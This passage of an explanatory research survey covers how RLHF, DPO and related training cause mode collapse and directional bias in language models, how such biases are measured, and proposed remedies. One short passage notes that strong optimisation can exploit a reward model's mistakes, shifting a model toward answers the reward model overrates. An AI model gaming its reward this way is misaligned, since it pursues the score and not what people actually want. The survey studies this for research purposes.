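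They argue that variety also helps a model solve problems. If a model has learned to prefer one branch of geometry and a problem needs another, it may fail in the same way on every attempt. But they found that quality declined as the model approached the raters' exact proportions, and a compromise worked best. They suggest this may be partly because some ratings are wrong, and giving extra weight to the majority can correct random mistakes, as a vote does.

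GX-Chen and colleagues also attribute collapse to the objective, but argue that switching to a different type of KL penalty would not in itself prevent it. With a penalty weight of 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely before training. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same closed-form solution to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer that starts with some probability keeps some. Every such answer does keep some probability, but users will never see one whose probability is 1 in 10⁴³.

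When two answers earn the same reward, as correct answers usually do under a program that checks them, the formula instead predicts that their ratio will stay the same at any β. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers. Most of these runs settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured, but the rest settled on 2. The formula can't account for the runs that settled on 2, because equal rewards should have kept 1 ahead. The training process itself must have caused at least part of the collapse.

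Their own remedy raises the reward for less likely good answers just enough to make all good answers equally likely. In many runs, models trained this way kept producing both numbers. On open-ended questions, they averaged 4.1 to 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.9 to 4.0 for two standard methods. A second measure, based on differences in meaning, showed no improvement over those methods.

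Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, suggest how training could produce such a collapse. In their idealised model, which has no KL penalty, the log-odds between two outcomes i and j change at the rate

pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. While the model still gives some wrong answers, two correct ones have the same positive advantage, and the likelier of the two gains faster. A small early lead can grow in this way.

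If every outcome earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the equation given by Sinha and colleagues predicts no change. Their claim that collapse is unavoidable even when rewards are equal is therefore too strong. A KL penalty would also pull the odds back toward their starting values.

One proposed remedy is to divide each reward by how often the outcome occurs in the current batch. In a two-dimensional grid with four equally good targets, this method found all of them, while two existing methods concentrated on one. It is harder to apply to plans for a high street, because someone must decide when two differently worded plans count as the same outcome. A forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, also attributes concentration on one outcome to the way training updates the model, and proposes a rule that gives each action only a finite amount of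 reinforcement.

Zhang and colleagues attribute more of the effect to the data. If raters favour typical text, even a perfect reward model will learn that preference, and perfect optimisation will amplify it. They say this adds to the explanations based on the objective.

These explanations are largely compatible. The reward gap comes from raters, and β multiplies it. The closed form therefore predicts a shift only when there is a gap, and at β = 1 a small gap has a small effect. The experiment with 1 and 2 shows that training can reduce variety even when there is no gap.

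The disagreement about the target is harder to resolve. Xiao and colleagues want the model to reproduce the raters' proportions on questions that have no single correct answer. Slocum and colleagues also treat those proportions as a standard for fair representation, but accept some departure from them for the sake of quality. A developer who wants the best available answer every time could consider it a success if the model used the visitor framing 98 per cent of the time. We cannot determine how often an assistant should use that framing just from knowing that 55 per cent of raters prefer it.

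### How real training differs from the formula

The closed form treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. If raters prefer lists in answers about recipes, training on their preferences could also produce more lists in answers about shop rents, even if raters never compared answers on that topic.

Developers may also stop training before the model reaches the optimum, so the shift is usually smaller than β would suggest. Xiao and colleagues accept that early stopping can reduce the bias but argue that it cannot remove it, because training still moves the model toward a biased target.

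Strong optimisation can also exploit the reward model's mistakes. The language model then shifts toward answers that the reward model overrates, which raters may not prefer.

The penalty itself may differ from the one in the formula. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, some implementations of GRPO may have unintentionally estimated the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_base ‖ π). The optimum is then

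π(y | x) = (1/β) · π_base(y | x) / (Λ − r(x, y))

where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. From an even start with the same reward gap of 0.20, this gives the visitor framing 81 per cent at β = 10 and 89 per cent at β = 20, instead of 88 and 98. The shift is smaller but still far larger than the raters' slight preference.

Outsiders cannot calculate the shift in a commercial assistant because they don't know the starting model's probabilities, β or the scale of the rewards, so they have to estimate it from the assistant's answers.

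## How directional biases are detected and measured

To detect a directional bias, researchers compare a model's answers with those of an earlier version of the model, with its answers to another version of the prompt, or with an outside baseline. They also measure how much its answers to a single prompt vary, which can show that the range of answers has narrowed but not in which direction they are biased.

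### Comparing checkpoints

Researchers measure the effect of a training stage by comparing checkpoints (saved copies of the model's weights) from before and after it. They give both checkpoints the same prompts, sample answers with the same settings and subtract the earlier result from the later one. If 55 per cent of answers use the visitor framing before preference training and 80 per cent do afterwards, the shift is 25 percentage points. With 200 answers from each checkpoint, the margin of error on that shift is about 9 points.

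The settings have to match because temperature alone can change the shares. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a family of open models. They drew 16 answers to each prompt from every checkpoint at a temperature of 0.6, although 1.0 is recommended for the base model. They removed the chain of thought and measured only the final answers.

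This design can attribute a bias to a training stage, but it can't show whether the stage's training method or its data caused the bias. To separate the two, Karouzos and colleagues compared two versions of Olmo 3 that went through the same kinds of training on different data. The comparison only partly separates them, because one version started from a checkpoint of the other.

Dierking and colleagues trained two copies of the same starting model toward opposite ends of a value dimension, such as individualism versus collectivism, and kept everything else fixed. If the copies move in opposite directions, the preferences in the data must be the cause, because fine-tuning itself would have moved both the same way. An experiment like this shows what a kind of training can do, but not that the same training caused the bias of a particular commercial assistant.

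Outsiders can rarely tell which stage of training caused a bias in a closed model, because developers usually release only the finished version. Comparing successive releases helps little, since the data, the training methods and the network may all have changed. An exhaustive token search would require the developer's private reward model. The other designs work on closed models but measure only the combined effect of all the training.

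### Changing one irrelevant feature

Suppose the council officer asks for a rating from 1 (lower rents first) to 7 (fund events first). The officer asks ten times with a plain prompt and ten times with an added remark about having enjoyed a jazz festival at the weekend. The remark has no bearing on what the town needs, so a systematic change in the ratings is a bias. The usual score is

score = k · (treated mean − control mean) / (n − 1)

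where n is the number of points on the scale and k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means a shift in the predicted direction. If the mean goes from 3.2 to 4.4 and k is +1, the score is 1.2 / 6, or 0.20, which is a fifth of the full range.

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) used this score to test models for six human biases, including anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Each of the 30 short decision scenarios had a control and a treated version, and the models answered each version ten times in every condition. Dividing by n − 1 let Kraishan combine seven-option and eleven-option items.

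The average of the signed scores can hide a bias. If one scenario gives +0.3 and another −0.3, the average is zero even though the irrelevant feature changed both answers. Kraishan therefore also reports the magnitude, which ignores the sign. But random variation alone gives a magnitude above zero. For example, if single ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of one point and each version gets ten answers, a model that ignores the feature will still have an average magnitude of about 0.06.

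Kraishan collected 12,350 answers, but the statistical tests treat each scenario as one observation. Collecting more answers to the same scenario improves the estimate for that scenario but doesn't show how the model would respond to a different one. With only five scenarios per bias, some effects that had the same sign in all seven models were still not statistically significant.

The design provides causal evidence because only one feature of the prompt changes. But it depends on a disputable judgement that the feature is irrelevant. For example, a number in a question may be a hint, since people usually mention numbers for a reason. The design also misses any bias that affects both versions equally. A model that answers 6 with and without the jazz festival scores zero, however strongly it favours events. Researchers also have to think of the feature first, unless they search for candidates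 automatically.

### Classifying free-text answers

Many answers contain no rating, so researchers classify their stance or framing and calculate the share in each category. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, sorted answers into "agree", "disagree" and "neither". *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) instead places each answer on a five-point scale between two opposing positions and reports

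mean lean = average stance − 3

which runs from −2 to +2. A mean of zero can come from a model that always gives a balanced answer, or from one that takes each extreme half the time. The shares in each category distinguish the two.

The bias is the share of answers that use a framing minus a baseline share, so changing the baseline can reverse the bias's direction. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's 200 answers use the visitor framing, with a margin of error of 7 points, while 50 per cent of residents and 70 per cent of town planners would use it. The model leans toward that framing compared with residents and away from it compared with planners. Both 10-point differences exceed the margin of error, so neither is likely to be due to chance.

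Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found such a change of verdict with real political data. On Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches Swiss voters with candidates, 66 models placed to the left of the centre of parliament, measured from the answers of 184 elected members. Barmettler then asked flagship models to vote on 48 real referendums and compared their votes with the parties' recommendations. Five of the eight models compared agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party.

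The two tests differed in their topics and answer format as well as their baseline, with a yes-or-no vote replacing the four-point scale. The models' votes matched the voters' decision in 60 to 98 per cent of the referendums. Many of the referendum results were probably in the training text, so a high match may partly reflect memory.

Bias is also hard to measure when a model gives nearly the same answer for everyone. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models placed the values of almost all countries near the middle of each scale. Countries whose people really are near the middle will appear well represented, even if the model has learned nothing specific about them. The paper therefore also measures how far a model's answers for each country depart from the model's global average.

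### Measuring variety

Karouzos and colleagues used four measures of how much the answers to one prompt vary. Two of them rely on embeddings, lists of numbers that a network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The mean embedding distance is

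1 − average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers

The Vendi score uses the same similarities to estimate the effective number of distinct answers. We put the similarities of K answers in a table, divide every entry by K and find the table's eigenvalues λ, which here add up to one. The score is

exp(−Σ λ log λ)

Suppose three of a model's four answers are the same plan for a festival and the fourth is an unrelated plan to lower rents. The eigenvalues are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, so the Vendi score is e^0.56, or about 1.75. With two answers of each kind the score is 2, and with four unrelated answers it is 4. The mean embedding distances in these three cases are 0.50, 0.67 and 1.

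Real answers to the same question always resemble each other somewhat. Two answers with a similarity of 0.6 have a Vendi score of 1.65 rather than 2. The scores also depend on which network computes the embeddings, so we can compare scores only when they come from the same network.

The third measure looks for contradictions. A classifier estimates the probability that one answer implies another and the probability that it contradicts it. The score is

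1 − average of [P(implies) − P(contradicts)]

The score is near 0 if the answers all imply each other, near 1 if they are unrelated, and above 1 if they mostly contradict each other. Contradictory answers can come from different standpoints or from plain inconsistency, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell which.

The fourth counts distinct word sequences. Long texts contain more different sequences by chance, so the count U is divided by the number expected from T random draws out of V possibilities:

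U / (V · (1 − (1 − 1/V)^T))

Ten random draws from ten equally likely sequences give 6.5 different ones on average, so a text with five different sequences among its ten scores 5/6.5, or 0.77. This score measures only variety in wording. Because a model can describe the same festival in many different ways, the score can rise while the embedding distance falls, as happened with stories in Olmo 3.

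Mistakes also add variety. If a model solves a problem correctly half the time and makes a different error each time it fails, training that removes the errors will lower its variety score. Where a program could check the answers, Karouzos and colleagues recalculated the score using only the correct ones. Plans for high streets have no known correct answers, but a researcher could first remove those that people judge unworkable.

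None of the four measures shows which ideas have disappeared from a model's answers. A set of plans for festivals and murals can have the same Vendi score as a set of plans for festivals and lower rents. Researchers have to classify the answers to find out whether plans for lower rents have disappeared.

### Option order, wording and language

Questionnaires are cheap to run on a model, but small changes to a question can alter the result. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 opinion questions from international surveys and changed only the layout, by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human answers. A layout effect can therefore look like a cultural difference.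 The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

Averaging over different option orders removes a preference for the first option, but it can also make a model that ignores the questions look moderate. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, studied the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions that gives an economic and a social score. After averaging, a model that answers at random, or always picks the first option, scores at the centre. A model that always agrees can end up near an edge instead, because the test scores agreement as a political position.

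Debevc and colleagues tested each model with 300 combinations of language, wording, option order and other features, and split the variation in its score C into two parts:

Var(C) = average over s of Var(C | s) + variance over s of the average C given s

where s is one combination. The first part comes from the model's uncertainty when the prompt stays the same, and the second from changes to the prompt. A researcher who uses one wording a thousand times will estimate the score for that wording very precisely and learn nothing about the second part.

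Small changes in how a model is asked for its opinion can greatly change its answers. Röttger and colleagues tried ten near-identical wordings of the request. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the test's 62 propositions, and a small Mistral model did so on 14. Each model's overall scores moved by more than the gap between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's scores on the same test.

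Comparisons between models may be more reliable than any single score. Barmettler cites a 2026 study by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model explained over 90 per cent of the variance and phrasing less than 2 per cent. If a change of wording shifts all models' scores in the same direction, their ranking stays the same even though every score is wrong.

A model's answers can also vary with the language used. In Barmettler's referendum test, GPT-5.4 answered consistently across German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98 per cent of the votes, but a Mistral model did so on only 50 per cent.

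The mix of proposals also matters, because a model that rejects most proposals would look conservative if all of them were progressive. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only 3 of the 48 referendums. It rejected 91 per cent of the proposals where yes was the progressive vote and 94 per cent of those where yes was the conservative vote, so the pattern is an aversion to change rather than a lean to one side.

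### Forced choices and refusals

The Political Compass Test has no neutral option, and most of the studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed told the model to pick a side. Without that instruction, the most compliant of the ten models they tested gave a valid answer 76 per cent of the time, and four models never did. In a sample of the invalid answers, 63 per cent presented arguments for both sides.

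Next, they asked GPT-3.5 and the Mistral model to write a short piece, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on each proposition. On roughly a third of the propositions, the models mostly agreed when choosing an option and mostly disagreed when writing. The reverse did not happen on any proposition. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) pairs multiple-choice questions with open ones partly because models may tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. Such a tendency would explain the one-way change, but so would a tendency to disagree when writing opinion pieces. Each model's written stance also changed with the writing task on at least ten propositions.

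A neutral option can also remove an apparent bias completely. Earlier work had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues reproduced an unequal ranking with a four-point scale, but when they added a midpoint, the model chose "no preference" for every pair of countries. They attribute the ranking largely to the format. The ranking may still matter, because a model that has learned to decline an explicit comparison of lives could favour one country in a task with no neutral option.

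The same disagreement affects the left-leaning scores that many studies report. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) suggests that these scores may come from forced choices, because a model that can hedge doesn't have to take a side. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test by arguing that results from other questionnaires lean the same way. If those questionnaires also force a choice, they may have the same problem.

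*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared models' forced choices about geopolitics with their choices after one or two sentences of reasoning. The direction of the bias matched in six of seven models. The models still had to finish with A or B, so the test does not show what they would write without being given two options.

Refusals make the results less certain because the missing answers may differ from the rest. Suppose 100 answers about rent control contain 40 in favour, 20 against and 40 refusals. Leaving out the refusals puts support at 67 per cent, while counting them all as answers against puts it at 40 per cent. *Templated or fully synthetic?* excluded refusals, which made up 5 per cent of answers to one kind of prompt and 2 per cent to another, so excluding them could change the results only slightly. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 per cent of the referendum questions in Barmettler's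 main condition, too many for any adjustment to produce a usable score.

### AI judges

Sorting thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. This works well for simple categories. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, GPT-4 matched human labels on at least 99 per cent of 200 answers, but the prompts had told the models being tested to take a clear stance. Judging how far an answer leans is harder. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average score of three AI judges had a correlation of 0.63 with human ratings of 100 answers. The researchers had picked the condition in which the judges agreed least, so the typical correlation may be higher.

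Models used as judges have their own preferences from training. *PoliticsBench* (2026) gave three judges control texts to score on a scale where positive scores mean left-leaning. The left-leaning text averaged 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5. The judges agreed closely, but averaging their scores does not remove a lean they share. Subtracting 15.5 from every score would be a rough correction, although one text is little to base it on.

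Features unrelated to stance can influence a judge too. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* found that even strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were susceptible to several of the twelve biases it tested. These biases are a particular problem when comparing checkpoints, because post-training changes the length, layout and confidence of answers along with their content. A judge that tends to classify confident answers as taking a side will report a change of stance when only the tone has changed.

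Human labels make it possible to estimate and correct simple errors. Suppose a judge recognises 90 per cent of the answers with the visitor framing, but also applies that label to 20 per cent of the others. If the true share is p, the judge will report

0.9p + 0.2(1 − p)

A reported share of 76 per cent then implies a true share of 80 per cent. The correction is valid only if the error rates are the same for every model and checkpoint being compared.

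The categories in the judge's instructions also need to be chosen carefully. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) uses a single label for answers that treat both options equally and answers that make no choice because there is too little information. A researcher who wants to know whether a model presents both sides needs a separate label for each.

*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of bias in international conflicts, took several precautions in scoring answers. Its main judge was Claude Opus 4.5, and the study tested no models from that judge's developer. A second judge from another company scored the same answers. The researchers also checked the scores against human ratings and repeated the judging with the countries' names hidden. The two judges ranked the models consistently, and hiding the names made little difference.

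### A short protocol

1. Before collecting answers, write down the framings to count, the baseline and the smallest difference that would matter. Khan and colleagues recommend registering such plans in advance, because a researcher who can choose a format afterwards can support very different conclusions.
2. Write at least 20 different prompts that real users might send. Röttger and colleagues advise testing models in the situations that prompted the concern, so a worry about advice to councils calls for requests that councils would make.
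3. Ask each prompt at least ten times, in new conversations. Record the temperature, system prompt, language, model version and date, since, as Kraishan notes, a provider can update a model without changing its name.
4. To test a suspected influence, add it to a copy of each prompt and change nothing else. If the prompts offer options, vary their order and run versions with and without a neutral choice.
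5. Have two people label about 200 answers without knowing which model or prompt version produced them. Use an AI judge for the rest only if it matches their labels well, and choose one from a different developer.
6. Report refusals as a separate category, and show how far the result could move if they had all gone one way.
7. Calculate margins of error from the differences between prompts, not from the total number of answers.
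8. Compare the result with at least two baselines. If the developer has released earlier checkpoints, repeat the test on them with the same settings to find the stage at which the bias appeared.

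## How training narrows the range of ideas

Language models tend to give similar answers when asked for ideas repeatedly, and their answers also tend to resemble those of other models. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured both tendencies using 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots. Each of 25 models answered every request 50 times at a temperature of 1. In 79 per cent of cases, the average cosine similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8.

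They repeated the test at a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which allows a wider range of tokens when the model is less certain. About 61 per cent of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, reached 0.81. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". Someone who asks a second model for a fresh idea may therefore get much the same one. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text that other models wrote, but they did not test either explanation.

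### How similar two different ideas look

Two answers with a high similarity can still express different ideas. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to different requests, which had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison with pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

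These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent were above 0.8. Pairs in the min-p test exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. The ideas therefore still converge somewhat, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same request.

Schaeffer and colleagues also used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. Of 750 answers from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80.5 per cent mentioned a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so this example is more extreme than the general pattern. But across all the topics, the average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, so these newer models show no clear improvement on the older ones.

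Neither paper compares the models with people. The river is a very old metaphor for time, and most people might choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of answers from online workers but discarded it because they suspected language models had written most of the answers.

### Counting distinct answers

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, counted distinct answers instead of measuring similarity. They treated two answers as different if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so changing the characters' names does not make a new story. They trained a classifier on 1,000 pairs they labelled themselves, and its labels matched theirs on 79 per cent of a test set.

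Twenty models answered 1,100 prompts ten times each. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76 distinct answers in ten and GPT-4o gave 2.88. Smaller models often gave more varied answers. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 averaged 5.66 distinct answers, while the 27-billion-parameter version averaged 3.03. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025.

Variety is of little use if the extra answers are bad, so the benchmark also scores usefulness:

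utility = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) · Σ pⁱ⁻¹ · nᵢ · uᵢ, summing over the k answers

Here uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, and nᵢ is 1 if the answer differs from all the earlier ones and 0 otherwise. The chance that the user asks for another answer is p, set at 0.8. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score 2.24. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.36. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters gave the largest number of distinct answers, 6.74 out of ten, but scored only 2.81 because many of them were poor.

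Eight of the researchers also wrote answers to 100 of the prompts, and these were more varied than most models'. This is weak evidence about people in general. The writers all worked or studied at one institution, which probably made them less varied than the public, but they knew what the benchmark was for.

### Where Olmo 3 loses variety

Karouzos and colleagues traced the loss of variety through 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They used 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, ranging from code and summaries to stories and questions about contested values.

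The checkpoints belong to three lines of training that start from the same base model. The Think line trains the model to write a chain of thought. Its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses about 2.3 million examples written by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line trains the model to answer directly. Its SFT starts from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint and adds about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Both lines then go through direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The third line, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model.

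The table shows how each stage changed the average embedding distance between answers, in percentage points of the base model's level.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct lines both lost about two-thirds of the base model's variety, but at different stages. After SFT, Think had little variety left for DPO to remove, while Instruct had more. A study of Think alone would therefore attribute almost all the narrowing to SFT, while a study of Instruct alone would attribute a large share to DPO.

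Instruct's starting checkpoint had already lost 62 points, so its 38-point loss means the second round of SFT restored some of the variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of sources, and they advise developers who value variety not to fine-tune on the output of only one or two models. The advice is plausible, but the two sets of examples also differ in other ways, such as whether they include reasoning.

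The average Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct answers, fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. On average, 16 answers from one of the final models vary slightly less than two completely unrelated answers would.

Wording did not narrow in the same way. Training made the Think line's stories more alike, with the embedding distance falling from 0.54 to 0.20, but their score for variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. An AI judge preferred the stories from the final Think and Instruct models to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time.

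Think lost the most variety on tasks where people's values and beliefs differ. It lost 78 per cent of its variety on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics. This result alone is not evidence that the model shifted toward any particular view.

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the typicality-bias explanation, found that both stages reduced variety in another open model family, Tulu 3. When they asked for poems, the variety score fell from 45.4 in the base model to 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO.

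Olmo 3 is poor evidence about the effect of human raters, because GPT models judged some of the preference pairs in the Instruct line. Kirk and colleagues (2024) tested RLHF more directly. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), they found that RLHF reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference to variety when models followed general instructions.

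### Removing wrong answers

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. To estimate how much, Karouzos and colleagues compared the embedding distance among all answers (Dₐ) with the distance among correct ones (D_c) on six checkable tasks. The share of the loss that reflects real narrowing is

(fall in D_c) / (fall in Dₐ)

Suppose training reduces the distance among all answers from 0.30 to 0.10 and the distance among correct answers from 0.20 to 0.08. The distance falls by 0.20 among all answers and by 0.12 among correct ones, so 60 per cent of the lost diversity is real narrowing and the rest comes from removing errors.

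In Olmo 3, real narrowing made up 83 per cent of the loss of diversity on instructions with checkable requirements and 57 to 64 per cent on mathematics. On two sets of programming problems, the shares were 38 per cent and less than 10 per cent. The low figures for code may be partly due to the measure, which compared embeddings. When the researchers compared the structure of correct programs instead, the Think model's solutions were clearly more alike than those of the base model and RL-Zero.

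Lost variety also makes it less useful to ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer. On school mathematics problems, this method raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by 0.4. Think already got 93 per cent right on a single attempt, so it had little room to improve. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the method reduced every model's accuracy because the repeated answers tended to contain the same misconception.

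### Reinforcement learning without the earlier stages

RL-Zero kept 93 per cent of the base model's variety, so reinforcement learning does not always narrow a model much. But its rewards came mostly from programs that check answers, not from a reward model that might favour long or familiar ones. The training also had no penalty for moving away from the base model. We therefore can't infer from RL-Zero how much variety would survive if a developer applied RLHF directly to a base model.

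RL-Zero may also have kept its variety because training changed it less. Its stories beat the base model's only about half the time, as we would expect if training had not affected its story writing. RL-Zero also got 50 to 61 per cent of the school mathematics problems right, compared with 93 per cent for Think and 80 per cent for Instruct, so more of its variety came from errors.

Even checkable rewards can reduce the variety of a model's output. The RL-Zero versions rewarded for following instructions kept 99 per cent of the base model's variety on average, but those rewarded for working code kept 88 per cent. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning reduced variety on school mathematics by 37 points.

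Reward models may narrow the range of answers further if they score some answers higher than others that people like equally. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. The scores of six reward models correlated less with the average human rating when the answers were of similar quality. Part of that drop is statistical, because correlations usually weaken when the ratings cover a smaller range. If the rest is real, training could favour some of these answers for reasons that few people share.

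### Too uniform or too varied

A model can also be more varied than the people it is supposed to represent. Skobelev and colleagues measure this with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

C(p) = Σ p(y)²

If residents would divide their answers 50, 30 and 20 per cent among the visitor, rents and homes framings, their collision probability C is 0.38. An assistant that divides its answers 80, 12 and 8 per cent has a C of 0.66. The ratio R of the assistant's C to the residents' is about 1.7, and any value above 1 means that the assistant is too uniform. An assistant that used each framing equally often would have an R of 0.88, so it would be too varied.

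R does not show the direction of a bias. If the assistant chose rents 50 per cent of the time and visitors 30 per cent, R would be 1 even though the two shares were the wrong way round.

Skobelev and colleagues asked four models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters to answer three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Three models gave answers that were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth had a ratio close to 1. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on real people's answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four had median ratios within 10 per cent of 1 on every survey. Training on too few examples could make the answers more uniform, and the ratio for the model that had started close to 1 rose to 2.2 on one survey before it recovered.

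The models differed more from each other on programming problems. Before fine-tuning, the two Qwen models' programs were more varied than people's accepted solutions, and the two Gemma models' programs were less varied. Fine-tuning on people's solutions moved all four models closer to the human level of variety.

The researchers also prove a limit on how far the collision probabilities of a target p and a model q can differ:

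|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

As a model gets closer to the distribution it is learning, its variety must approach that distribution's variety. But the limit on the difference can be loose, since a divergence of 0.04 still allows a difference of 0.2 in C, which is large when the target's C is only 0.38.

This appears to contradict *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026), which found that more fine-tuning examples made a model's stories less varied. It also found that larger base models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but that the larger instruction-tuned versions usually wrote less varied ones. The paper attributes this to larger models fitting the narrow fine-tuning data more closely.

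Both results are consistent with a model learning the variety in its training examples. The surveys contained thousands of people's answers, whereas ordinary instruction data cover a much smaller range. Fine-tuning can therefore correct a lack of variety only if the developer has enough examples from the population the model should match. For high streets, the developer would need many proposals from residents, shopkeepers or whichever group it chose as the baseline.

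Springer and colleagues suggest changing pretraining instead. They put a short description of each document's topic and other features before its text, so the model learns to predict the description first. SFT then trains the model to write answers that fit a given description, but does not directly adjust how it predicts descriptions. When someone asks for a story, the model samples a description and then writes a story to match. In a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this method removed about 85 per cent of the gap in variety between the base model and the fine-tuned one.

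Developers can also reward variety during reinforcement learning. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by comparing six answers to the same prompt, each written under a different role number. An answer earned a bonus for differing from the most similar of the other five, but only if its quality was high enough. In 100 answers to a request for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, up from 18 before training. The model needs the role numbers to produce this variety, and without them it is meant to behave like an ordinary assistant.

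### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Users can get more variety without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, and a probability for each. A model asked for one joke may give the same most likely joke every time, but its most likely response to a request for a set of jokes with probabilities is a list of several different ones.

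They tested this on poems, stories and jokes with models such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each topic received 30 answers in lists of five. On a scale where 100 means the answers have nothing in common, average variety increased by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, from 11.4 to 21.9 for poems, from 22.2 to 34.7 for stories and from 30.0 to 62.5 for jokes. Avoiding repetition within a list is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because most pairs among the 30 answers come from different lists.

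Asking for probabilities accounts for only part of the gain. Asking for five jokes without probabilities already raised variety to 58.8. On a four-point scale, people rated the variety of the jokes at 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. Adding probabilities made a larger difference for poems, which were rated 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 in the same order.

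These gains are possible even if the loss of variety is in the model's weights, because the weights determine the probabilities for every possible prompt. Training can make one joke dominate the answers to a plain request and still leave the model able to produce others when the request changes. The gains therefore need not conflict with the conclusion by Karouzos and colleagues that the loss is in the weights and that changes at the time of use cannot fully solve it. They based this conclusion partly on a test in which switching off the chain of thought did not restore variety.

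The results for Tulu 3 fit this explanation. After DPO, its poems kept 23.8 per cent of the base model's variety with a plain request and 66.8 per cent with verbalized sampling. Much of the variety was still available, but verbalized sampling did not recover about a third of it. Springer and colleagues also found that asking for several stories at once reduced the gap with the base model without closing it. People who make an ordinary request still get the narrower range of answers.

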